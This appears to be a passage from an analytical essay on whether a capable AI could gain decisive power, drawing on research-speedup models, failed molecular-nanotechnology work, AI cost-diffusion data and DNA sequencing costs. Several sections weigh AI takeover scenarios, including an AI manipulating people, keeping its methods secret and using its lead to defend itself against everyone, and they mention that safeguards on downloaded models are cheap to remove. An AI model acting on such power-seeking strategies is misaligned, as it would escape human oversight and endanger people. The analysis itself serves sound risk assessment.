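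He holds the research budget fixed instead of the number of experiments, which raises the maximum speedup. Suppose thinking and experiments each take half of a laboratory's budget. If thinking becomes free, the laboratory can spend everything on experiments and run twice as many. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress can speed up fourfold instead of twofold. This works only if the laboratory can buy the extra experiments at the usual price, which is more realistic for routine tests than for time on the only machine of its kind.

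About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for people. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely productive at everything they do now, and people kept doing the rest, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, because the other half needed physical equipment, the factor would be 1.44.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. If it took over a quarter of that work, and all machines were infinitely productive, progress could be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress could be at most 225 times as fast. To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over at least roughly half of the human tasks, however good it was at them. Jones concludes that the range of research tasks AI can do probably matters much more than extreme skill at a few of them.

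The figures of 4 and 225 assume that accelerators and telescopes become infinitely productive along with the AI, and Jones points out that the gains would be smaller if they didn't. By his formula, if everything except physical equipment became free, and equipment had taken a share s of the budget, progress could speed up by at most 1/s². If half of today's machine spending went on such equipment, s would be a sixth and the limit would be 36. In a field where one machine took 80% of the budget, the limit would be about 1.6. The same AI could therefore speed up some fields much more than others. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

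All of these numbers assume an elasticity of 0.5, and the evidence for that value is indirect. Jones takes it from a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found an elasticity below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical one. But they estimated it from differences between researchers, so it measures how well one researcher makes up for another. That may be quite different from how well thinking makes up for experiments. As the table shows, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ceiling from 2 to 16.

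Jones also argues from experience. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that he says would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. This is good evidence that greatly speeding up one task can do little to speed up a field. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do all of the thinking, because arithmetic was never most of what economists did.

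### Known laws, unpredictable machines

Most machines an AI might want to build would work under conditions where physicists already know the basic laws. The difficulty is calculating what those laws imply. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 forum post written against Yudkowsky's scenario, makes this its main argument. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a large, complicated system directly from the laws of particle physics, so scientists use approximate models and check them against experiments. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every part. Molecular machinery has no catalogue of tested parts, and somebody would have to create one.

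Attempts to build things atom by atom show how this can go wrong. Eric Drexler made the idea famous by proposing tiny factories that would assemble products from individual molecules. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build one. They planned first to learn to place atoms on diamond with a mechanical tool, then to build complex structures, do this on a large scale, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023.

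Nearly everyone in the project worked on theory. In one paper they simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool failed four times out of five with a tip containing germanium, and every time with one containing silicon. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool worked every time. Two careful calculations disagreed about a single step, and an experiment was the obvious way to find out which was right.

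Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had criticised the idea in a debate in 2004 and then agreed to test it. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group in the world had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, so the team would have struggled to tell whether a carbon atom had landed in the right place. They moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and built a tiny switch that they could flip by pushing it with the tip of a microscope. The diamond work seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone in the project placing a carbon atom on diamond.

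This is a good example of old equipment failing to supply what a new instrument would. The theorists had a design, but the difficulty of seeing whether it worked held them back. However, the project was small and short of money, and Drexler had deliberately chosen diamond as a hard test. Researchers had been pushing single atoms around on other surfaces since 1990. We can therefore infer little from the failure about easier materials, or about what a much larger effort could have done.

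### How many rounds of trial and error?

*Contra EY*, a 2022 post, estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The estimate comes from how long people took to turn new inventions into useful products. The Wright brothers spent four years on their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Vaccines based on messenger RNA took 36 years to go from the laboratory to mass manufacture. The post contrasts these with famous projects that were quick because they built on decades of earlier work, such as the American P-80 fighter jet, which engineers designed and built in 143 days.

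The contrast is useful and resembles the one between frontier cost and reproduction cost, but 30 years is a poor estimate for an AI. As one commenter pointed out, the totals include years when few people were working on the problem or had a reason to hurry. For example, the post's figure for the atomic bomb is 40 years, starting from Einstein's theory of relativity, although physicists discovered nuclear fission less than seven years before the first bomb exploded. The histories show that new inventions usually take several rounds of building and testing, but not how long those rounds would take if someone pursued them as fast as possible.

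The minimum time is the number of rounds that have to happen one after another, multiplied by the length of each. According to a comment quoted in *Contra EY*, a new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product, even with the right machinery in place. Ten rounds at that speed would take between 2.7 and 4.6 years, even if the AI spent no time thinking between them. Better machines that cut each round to one week would reduce the total to ten weeks, but someone would first have to build them.

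People who find Yudkowsky's scenario plausible reply that a superhuman designer would need fewer rounds. In his answer to *Making Nanobots*, Yudkowsky returned to his protein-folding precedent and added that a designer, unlike a scientist who has to explain whatever nature provides, can choose structures that are unusually easy to predict. Another commenter quoted Drexler's example of water in a pipe. Nobody can predict the details of the turbulence, but the tap still works because the engineer only needs to know that the flow stays within certain limits.

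I think this is the best reply to the critics because it explains how a designer could succeed without solving the hardest scientific problems. It also weakens the argument from simulation, since an AI could simulate a few basic parts in detail and use simpler models for the rest, as chip designers do. The post's author responds that people needed many experiments to find reliable designs for parts like transistors. AlphaFold had an easier problem because all proteins are made from the same small set of well-studied building blocks. Predicting a protein's shape also doesn't tell you everything about what it does.

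The AI might also run its trials at the same time. It could number a million designs in binary and use each of the twenty yes-or-no tests to find one digit of the right design's number, so one round would be enough. But real experiments are rarely that informative, and some questions only arise once earlier ones are answered. Parallel work wouldn't have rescued the diamond project, because a hundred teams placing carbon atoms would have learned very little if none of them could see the surface.

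Trying several plans at once has a similar weakness. If each step of a fifty-step plan works 95% of the time, the whole plan works about 8% of the time. Thirty such plans would give a 91% chance that at least one worked, provided they failed for unrelated reasons. If they all depended on the same unknown fact about how molecules behave, they would probably fail together. According to the post, even ten thousand parallel attempts wouldn't be enough, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

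Finally, the AI might choose an easier route that avoids new machines. *Making Nanobots* accepts that an AI wouldn't need molecular machinery to take control of people and institutions, and could use people against each other instead. This is a serious weakness in the view that new powers need new machines, because decisive power might not need new powers at all. But Yudkowsky's example was supposed to show that an AI could stop depending on people almost immediately, and an AI that works through people still needs them to make its chips and keep the electricity on. The post concludes only that people could probably delay the invention of self-copying molecular machines by years, if the AI's operators wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little.

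## The case that cheap capacity is cheap for rivals too, tested on AI's own costs

If a capable AI could do everything it needed with ordinary factories, hired laboratories and machines already on sale, governments and large companies could buy the same things. They would also start with armies, more money and more factories. As a capability gets cheaper, more of them can afford it, so a low price alone gives nobody a lead. On this view, an AI would be ahead only in things its rivals couldn't yet buy or copy.

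Rivals also learn by watching, which is partly why Mansfield's imitators paid about a third less than the innovators. The argument can work even if no rival is as clever as the AI, but only if old capabilities spread faster than the AI can turn its lead in new ones into lasting control. AI development is a good test because researchers have recorded what the newest models cost and how quickly the cost of matching them falls.

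### Why the biggest spenders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how AI capabilities spread. A developer spends a sum i on computing power. Hardware prices determine how many calculations the money buys, and the quality of the training methods determines how well the finished model performs after that many calculations. In symbols,

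p = f_a(f_h(i))

where p is performance, f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. They measure performance directly, for example by how well a language model predicts the next word, and they assume that the developer has enough data.

Chips and training methods both improve over time, which produces the access and performance effects. For example, training a program to classify pictures in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, someone with $5 could do what used to take over $1,000 (the access effect), and someone with $1,000 could train a better program than before (the performance effect).

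Suppose a large company spends $100 million on each model, a smaller firm spends $1 million and a hobbyist spends $10,000. Some new capability would cost $1 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold every year. The large company gets the capability after one year, the small firm after three and the hobbyist after five. By then, the large company's $100 million buys as much as $10 trillion would have bought at the start. The hobbyist has caught up with something the company could do four years earlier, and the company can still outspend the hobbyist 10,000 to one. In general, a developer that spends R times less than the leader reaches each capability

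T = ln R / ln f

years later, where f is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the cost fell only 2.5-fold a year, the small firm would be five years behind the large company instead of two.

This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays the same, that improvements reach everyone at once, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI published the design of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. But smaller groups can rent access to a model they could not afford to train, download one that its developer has released, or steal one.

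The leader's advantage shrinks when a field reaches a *performance ceiling*, beyond which improvement is either impossible or no longer useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more has barely improved them since. Followers' costs keep falling, so they catch up. Military power sometimes works like this. A country that can already destroy any attacker gains little from another thousand warheads, and a rival with a much smaller arsenal may still be able to deter it.

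Other contests have no such ceiling because whoever is better wins. Pilz and colleagues point to automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can be worth a lot. If war between automated armies resembled trading, a small lead could matter far more than the difference in performance suggests. The claim that cheap capacity favours nobody is therefore most convincing for powers that only need to reach a certain level to be useful, and least convincing for head-to-head contests.

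### What the newest models cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten most computationally demanding of their time. Counting the energy used in the final training run and the value the hardware lost during it, the paper finds that the cost has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). When the cost is estimated from cloud rental prices instead, the growth is 2.5-fold a year.

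The training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost an estimated $40 million. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Because OpenAI can use the chips again, $40 million is a fair estimate of the run's cost, but a rival who couldn't rent chips would need about $800 million before starting. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up between 29% and 49% of the total development cost.

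*Trends in AI* (2026), a more recent set of estimates that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November, gives a different growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows 49% a year. These estimates are roughly consistent, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. Developers have therefore increased the computing power they use much faster than its price has fallen.

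However, a chart that Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch's database shows the cost of the most expensive known training run growing only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. Developers now disclose little, and the database has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart may be missing the largest runs. Over three years, costs would rise eightfold at the twofold rate and 43-fold at the 3.5-fold rate. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, while the chart still shows hundreds of millions.

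According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on all computing, not just training runs, is growing fourfold a year. In all of these estimates, costs are rising, though at different rates.

### How fast an old level of performance gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly the cost of using a model of a given quality falls. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The paper takes prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. It then estimates how fast this cost fell for models with the same score. Its main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a careful buyer would choose those.

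The table shows how many times cheaper a fixed score became each year.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% confidence interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. On the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the overall decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers.

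Over the same period, running the best available model on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best answers took far more computation. The cost of frontier AI has therefore risen while the cost of reproducing earlier results has fallen, both for training models and for using them.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found faster declines in the price per token. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rate across all the milestones Epoch examined ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch doubted that they would last. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count the cost of running the whole test. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to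 use.

Epoch AI has since become more cautious about its token figures. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls roughly five to ten times a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The article warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which would make the decline look faster than it is.

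### The dispute over the price of a finished task

A rival wants work done, however many tokens it takes. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. That matches an estimate by Roodman and his colleague Luke Emberson of how fast the price of completed tasks has fallen since 2023.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in the price per token and no clear fall in the price per task. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of capability. Adjusted for capability, prices per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models entered the market, and there was no decline between January and July 2026. Every interval for the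 change in price per completed task included zero.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu acknowledges that the data can't test Epoch's estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's work. The token counts also come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. More importantly, Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while Epoch tracks the cheapest way to do a given task. If ten equally good models all cost $10 and one drops to $1, the lowest price falls by 90% but the average falls by only 9%.

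A rival trying to repeat what a leading AI could do last year would buy the cheapest model that could do it, so Epoch's kind of measure is closer to reproduction cost. But it also depends more on accurate benchmarks, because a cheap model that saw the test questions during training will score as well as an expensive one without being as useful. Zhu found signs of this contamination in six benchmarks. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated price decline much slower under two of three statistical treatments.

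Another way to compare rich and poor users is to cap spending on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost. It found that progress was about as fast with limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost as with no limit. One weakness is that models pass few of the longest tasks, and those they pass are probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

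Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models improved only 14% faster in mathematics and 12% faster in software than models at a constant cost. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier. But on science questions, the best models improved 48% faster. These results suggest that a rival with less to spend on using AI is often months behind, not years. They are weaker evidence about rivals who have to train a model themselves.

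### How far behind the copies are

Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in computing. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a better model in about three hours for $73, in a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. It helped that Karpathy knew GPT-2's design, could use improvements that other people had published, and rented his chips instead of buying them.

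If that rate held for larger models, it would give a rough idea of how long a rival would take to train its own copy. If leaders and followers all raised their spending 2.4-fold each year while training became 2.5 times cheaper, the largest run each could afford would grow sixfold a year. A developer spending a tenth as much as the leader would then be about 1.3 years behind, and one spending a hundredth as much would be about 2.6 years behind. A government that matched the leader's spending would have no financial lag, though it might lack the know-how. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so these estimates could easily be wrong for the largest runs.

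Rivals don't always have to train their own models, because some companies release *open-weight* models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that in March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. In computer security, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about six or seven months behind the leading closed models.

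Rivals also have plenty of hardware to run such models on. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half. But the rest belonged to many owners, who might not work together against a common threat, and Epoch thinks the leading companies' share could grow.

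A lag of six or seven months seems too short for an AI to out-produce its rivals. With Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, the leader would have about 1.4 times the output of a rival that started with the same resources and followed the same path. Most AIs would start with far less than a large country, so the lead would help them even less. This is the best evidence that cheap capacity wouldn't give one AI decisive power, at least if the AI had to gain that power through production.

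But the lag is short partly because companies choose to publish. An AI seeking decisive power would have no reason to release itself or describe its methods, and neither would a company that wanted to keep its lead. A rival would have to rely on its own research or on theft. Pilz and colleagues also mention that a leader's models might become good enough to speed up research on chips and algorithms. The leader would then improve faster than its followers, and a lead of a few months could grow. Most of the evidence so far comes from a period when many companies were competing, ideas spread quickly between them and people did most of the research, so we can't infer much from it about a leader that had stopped sharing and whose AI did its research.

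### Nielsen's opposite reading

The spread of old capabilities is reassuring if the worry is that one AI might overpower everyone else, but Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) treats that spread as the main danger. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms people at almost any kind of thinking and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen argues that such systems would be dangerous because they would confer power and make destructive technology easier to create. He considers it secondary whether a person or an out-of-control machine then uses that technology.

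Nielsen starts by observing that useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Even if one company had perfect control over its own AI, other developers might not train theirs to refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to be much more helpful with dangerous pathogens cost only a few hundred dollars.

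The argument depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", Nielsen's name for simple and cheap technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological progress would make devastation extremely likely unless the world developed much stronger policing and global governance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that the world may have been lucky with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost over $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but electricity with the energy of a thousand tonnes of explosive costs only around $50,000. Nuclear weapons remain scarce because the material they need is hard to make and a treaty controls it. Nobody knows whether every future weapon will have a similar obstacle, and Nielsen regards the hypothesis as an open question.

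Nielsen argues that even if very few people want to destroy the world, some do, and that mostly a lack of competence has stopped them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had over 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and it tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people. An AI that worked as a team of expert advisers could make such groups far more capable. He adds that many more people want power over others, and that competition between them could be dangerous even if none of them wanted a catastrophe.

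The more serious objection is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and would have AI to help them. Nielsen agrees that this usually works and expects it to keep working for a while, but he doubts that institutions could keep up if dangerous capabilities arrived suddenly. He concedes that people in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power. They would have been wrong, because laws and governments improved too.

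Nielsen's argument is compatible with the view that cheap capacity gives no AI a lead. If thousands of groups could each cause a catastrophe, nobody would have decisive power, because none could stop the others. The result might still be worse than one group being in charge. The argument also reveals a gap in the claim that equal prices keep rivals equal. An AI and a government could buy the same biological weapon at the same price and face very different consequences from using it, because a disease that threatens people doesn't threaten software. The difference would be smaller for an AI that still needed people to run its power stations.

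### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Cheap capacity would protect the world from an AI only if it helped defenders at least as much as attackers. Nielsen sees no reason why it must, since some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that the effect of greater investment by both sides on the balance between attack and defence varied a lot between military technologies. Some, such as missiles, probably favoured the attacker.

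Computer security may be a case where defenders benefit. Suppose a program has 20 security holes. The defender's tools find and fix each one with a probability of 80%, and the attacker's tools find each with a probability of 20%. Each hole then has a 4% chance of being both unfixed and known to the attacker, so the attacker has a 56% chance of getting in through at least one. If AI raises the defender's probability to 99% and the attacker's to 80%, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 15%. The attacker's probability rose by 60 percentage points and the defender's by only 19, but the defender still benefits because even a skilled attacker can't use a hole that has been fixed.

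This assumes that the defender looks first and that everyone installs the fixes. The better-equipped attacker would almost certainly get into a computer that hasn't been updated. The leading companies' head start is therefore valuable to defenders. During the six or seven months when only closed models can find a certain kind of hole, a lot of software could be repaired if the companies use their models for that and the software's owners cooperate. Pilz and colleagues note that companies may not do this without government contracts, and that defensive tools may need access to private networks or messages, which raises other problems.

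Defence is harder in biology than in software because defenders can't copy a medicine as easily as an update. They have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute it, and each step takes time even if the design is free. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Defenders may do better by making harmful materials harder to obtain, for example by screening DNA orders. That would restrict the AI's access to established capacity as well as everyone else's.

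Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leader's advantage in defence would be large against individuals but much smaller against well-funded states, whose models would be closer to the frontier. If a field reached a performance ceiling, the leader could still run many more copies of its model, which helps when defence means checking millions of systems. The leader could also use those copies to attack, so the benefit depends on who the leader is. An AI that already had the best models and the most computing power could use both to defend itself against everyone else.

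There is very little direct evidence on how the balance is shifting. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, after Anthropic had launched its model Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This counts against the idea that better models immediately cause a wave of attacks on ordinary people. But three months is a short time, and the polls asked individuals, whereas an AI trying to gain power would be more interested in banks, armies and electricity grids, where one successful attack could matter more than thousands of stolen passwords.

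## How far repetition became cheaper: DNA sequencers and lasers

Price data for AI models cover only a few years and come mostly from sellers' price lists. DNA sequencing has a longer and better record because the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports since 2001 from the laboratories it funds. Lasers are a useful comparison because a single invention made extremely powerful flashes of light affordable for universities, while the largest laser facilities kept getting more expensive.

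### The first genome and the second

NHGRI puts the cost of the first human genome sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion. That includes about $300 million for a rough draft, finished in June 2000, and about $150 million for turning the draft into a finished version by 2003. People often exaggerate the fall in cost by comparing the few hundred dollars that a genome costs now with the $3 billion approved for the Human Genome Project. For example, the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024) says that the original assembly cost around $3 billion. The United States ended up spending about $2.7 billion on the project, which also paid for new technology, chromosome maps, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics.

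NHGRI also estimated that a second sequence of the same kind, made in 2003 with the methods of the day, would have cost about $50 million, or 10 to 20 times less than the first. Mansfield's imitators, by comparison, saved about a third. The maps already existed and the laboratories had working production lines, so anyone repeating the project could have skipped much of the work. Nobody paid for a second reference genome in 2003, so the figure is hypothetical, but it suggests that a large saving was available before anyone had a new kind of machine.

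### The jump in 2008

The rest of the fall came from cheaper sequencing. The table divides the figures in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* into three periods. The last three columns are calculated from the costs.

| Period | Cost of a genome | Times cheaper | Average fall per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13 | 35% | 20 months |
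| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 923 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 14 | 22% | 34 months |

NHGRI compares these falls with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every two years. A cost that followed Moore's law would fall by about 29% a year. The cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than that before 2007 and slightly more slowly after 2011. If it had kept falling at its pre-2007 pace, sequencing a genome would have cost about $14,000 in May 2022 instead of $562.

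The laboratories changed their method between the first two periods. Until October 2007 their reports covered Sanger sequencing, in which a machine reads fragments of 500 to 600 letters, each in its own thin tube. From January 2008 the reports covered machines that read millions of fragments side by side on one surface. In the six months to April 2008 the cost of reading a million letters fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. Over the same months the total number of letters the laboratories had ever read less than doubled. At Wright's learning rate of 20%, the extra production would have lowered the cost by about 17%.

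The cost of sequencing a whole genome fell only fivefold in those six months because the new machines read much shorter fragments, of 75 to 150 letters. Short fragments are harder to place correctly, so a laboratory has to read each letter more times. NHGRI assumes an average of six reads per letter for the old machines and 30 for the new ones. This average is called the *coverage*, and most prices today are for a genome at thirtyfold coverage.

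The change was probably less abrupt than it looks. The first of the new machines went on sale in 2005, and the laboratories were trying them out before NHGRI switched its accounts over. But the new method did improve much faster than the old one had. Between April 2008 and October 2011 the cost of a genome fell another 175-fold, and the laboratories' total output grew almost 500-fold.

Volume at NHGRI's sequencing centres grew mostly because the cost fell, although those two figures could also fit a learning curve, in which growing volume pushes down the cost. NHGRI's spending on the centres fell from about $123 million in 2008 to $110 million in 2011, so the extra output didn't come from extra spending. The manufacturers may still have learned to make sequencing cheaper as they sold more machines around the world.

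Even in the slow third period, the cost of sequencing a genome fell sharply between April and July 2015, from $4,211 to $1,363, after Illumina, the largest maker of sequencers, released the HiSeq X Ten. The chemistry was much the same, and the saving came from running many machines in parallel. Illumina sold the X Ten as a set of ten machines for about $10 million, so only laboratories that could afford the set and had enough samples to keep it running could sequence genomes at the lower cost.

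### What the cost curve leaves out

NHGRI's figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and the price of the machines spread over three years. They exclude the cost of developing better methods, checking quality and managing individual projects, as well as nearly all of the analysis, such as comparing a genome with the reference sequence and working out what the differences mean. The curve therefore shows the cost of reading DNA with an existing method. A separate NHGRI programme, which aimed to bring the cost of a genome down to $1,000, funded some of the development of that method.

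The figures since January 2008 also apply only where a reference genome already exists. A laboratory with one can match each short fragment to its place in the genome. Without one, NHGRI notes, the laboratory would need higher coverage. The cheap genomes of 2022 therefore depend on the expensive one of 2003, and a laboratory sequencing a species with no reference genome would not get the same price.

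For most of the period the laboratories read the DNA of chickens, chimpanzees, honeybees, tumours and gut bacteria rather than whole human genomes. NHGRI multiplied the average cost per letter by the number of letters a human genome would need. The result can change a lot from one quarter to the next. It was $512 in August 2021 and $851 three months later, so the last digit of a figure like $562 isn't meaningful.

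Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the series isn't adjusted for inflation, so the real fall in cost was somewhat larger. But the research genomes in the series don't meet the standards that doctors need. A cancer laboratory may read a patient's DNA at more than ninetyfold coverage, which takes three times as much sequencing as a research genome.

### What a genome costs in 2026

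NHGRI's series stops in May 2022, and most of the figures since then are manufacturers' claims. Illumina (2025) says that sequencing a genome cost around $1 million on the earliest machine of this type, $20,000 by 2010 and $1,000 in 2015, and now costs about $200. According to a footnote in Illumina's *Broader, deeper sequencing with the NovaSeq X Series*, the $200 is a list price, covers only the supplies the machine uses up, and assumes 100 billion letters per genome. In another comparison on the same page, Illumina allows more than 120 billion letters for thirtyfold coverage, which would cost at least $240 at the same price per letter.

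Illumina's rivals claim lower prices. According to Biocompare, a trade publication, the American company Ultima Genomics promised a $100 genome in 2022 and an $80 one in 2025. An Ultima executive told Biocompare that the largest saving comes from replacing the usual glass slides with silicon wafers, which the chip industry already makes very cheaply. In October 2026 the company announced supplies that double the output of each wafer and bring the price of a genome to $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026). Sequencing has therefore become cheaper partly because a much bigger industry had already driven down the price of a component.

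In March 2026 the Swiss company Roche announced that a run on its new sequencer would cost $2,400 and produce 16 genomes, or $150 each. The Omics! Omics! blog post *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) compares this with the $100 a genome promised by two other makers, Element and Complete Genomics. It notes that Roche's price assumes each sensor chip is used 20 times, and that Roche hasn't said what a chip costs or who pays if one fails early. Roche's sequencer reads both strands of each DNA molecule to catch errors. The post cites an outside estimate that reading only one strand would cost about $30 a genome.

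What laboratories and their customers pay is harder to find out, and usually higher. In February 2024 a genome cost the Wellcome Sanger Institute, which runs one of the world's largest sequencing facilities, around $500. The institute was about to test an Ultima machine that was expected to cut this to about $100. In the spring of 2026 the sequencing company Novogene (2026) offered customers who prepared the DNA themselves a trillion letters for $2,599, or $260 for the 100 billion needed for a genome. Its smallest order was 50 billion letters for $350, or $700 per genome.

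One group of users reports a price closer to the manufacturers' claims. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes sequencing about 900 people between August and October 2025 for the "same cost as genotyping array", a cheap chip that checks only selected positions in the genome. The first 161 samples had an average coverage of almost 44, compared with the usual 30. The centre was reading 24 samples per wafer, up from 15 in an earlier project, so each sample needed fewer supplies.

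Much of the difference in cost per genome between small and large users comes from the price of the machine. Suppose a sequencer costs $1 million and a laboratory spreads this over three years, as NHGRI does. Ultima says its largest model can sequence 60,000 genomes a year. At that volume the machine adds less than $6 to the cost of each genome, but at 600 genomes a year it adds about $560. A small user can avoid this by paying a sequencing company with enough customers to keep a machine running.

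The supplies will also matter less as they get cheaper. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024) notes that labour, data management and analysis don't necessarily get cheaper when sequencing does. If these together cost $200 per genome, for instance, cutting the cost of supplies from $200 to $60 would lower the total by 35%, and even free supplies would only halve it.

### What the newest genomics costs

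NHGRI's sequencing budget grew from $23.3 million in 1996 to a peak of $199.3 million in 2002, then fell to $60.0 million in 2020, less than a third of the peak. In the year to September 2002, the laboratories it funded read about 35 billion letters of DNA, enough for two human genomes at the coverage they needed then. In the year to November 2020, they read about 4.3 quadrillion, enough for roughly 47,500 genomes at today's higher coverage.

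The budget is a poor guide to what the world spends on sequencing, because much of the work has moved to companies, hospitals and smaller research groups. Illumina alone takes in more than $4 billion a year. The most ambitious projects are a better guide to how the frontier cost has changed, and they have grown in two directions.

The Human Genome Project left out about 8% of the sequence, mostly long repetitive stretches that short fragments can't resolve. An international consortium published the first complete human genome only in 2022. Researchers who want more complete genomes need *long-read* machines, which read fragments of many thousands of letters and used to be far more expensive to run. Biocompare reports that a long-read genome from the American company Pacific Biosciences (PacBio) cost about $1,000 on its Revio machine, then about $500 after an improvement in 2024. It gives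 a list price of about $350 for the next version, while PacBio (2025) promised less than $300 for customers working at scale. Oxford Nanopore, a British competitor, was aiming for about $345.

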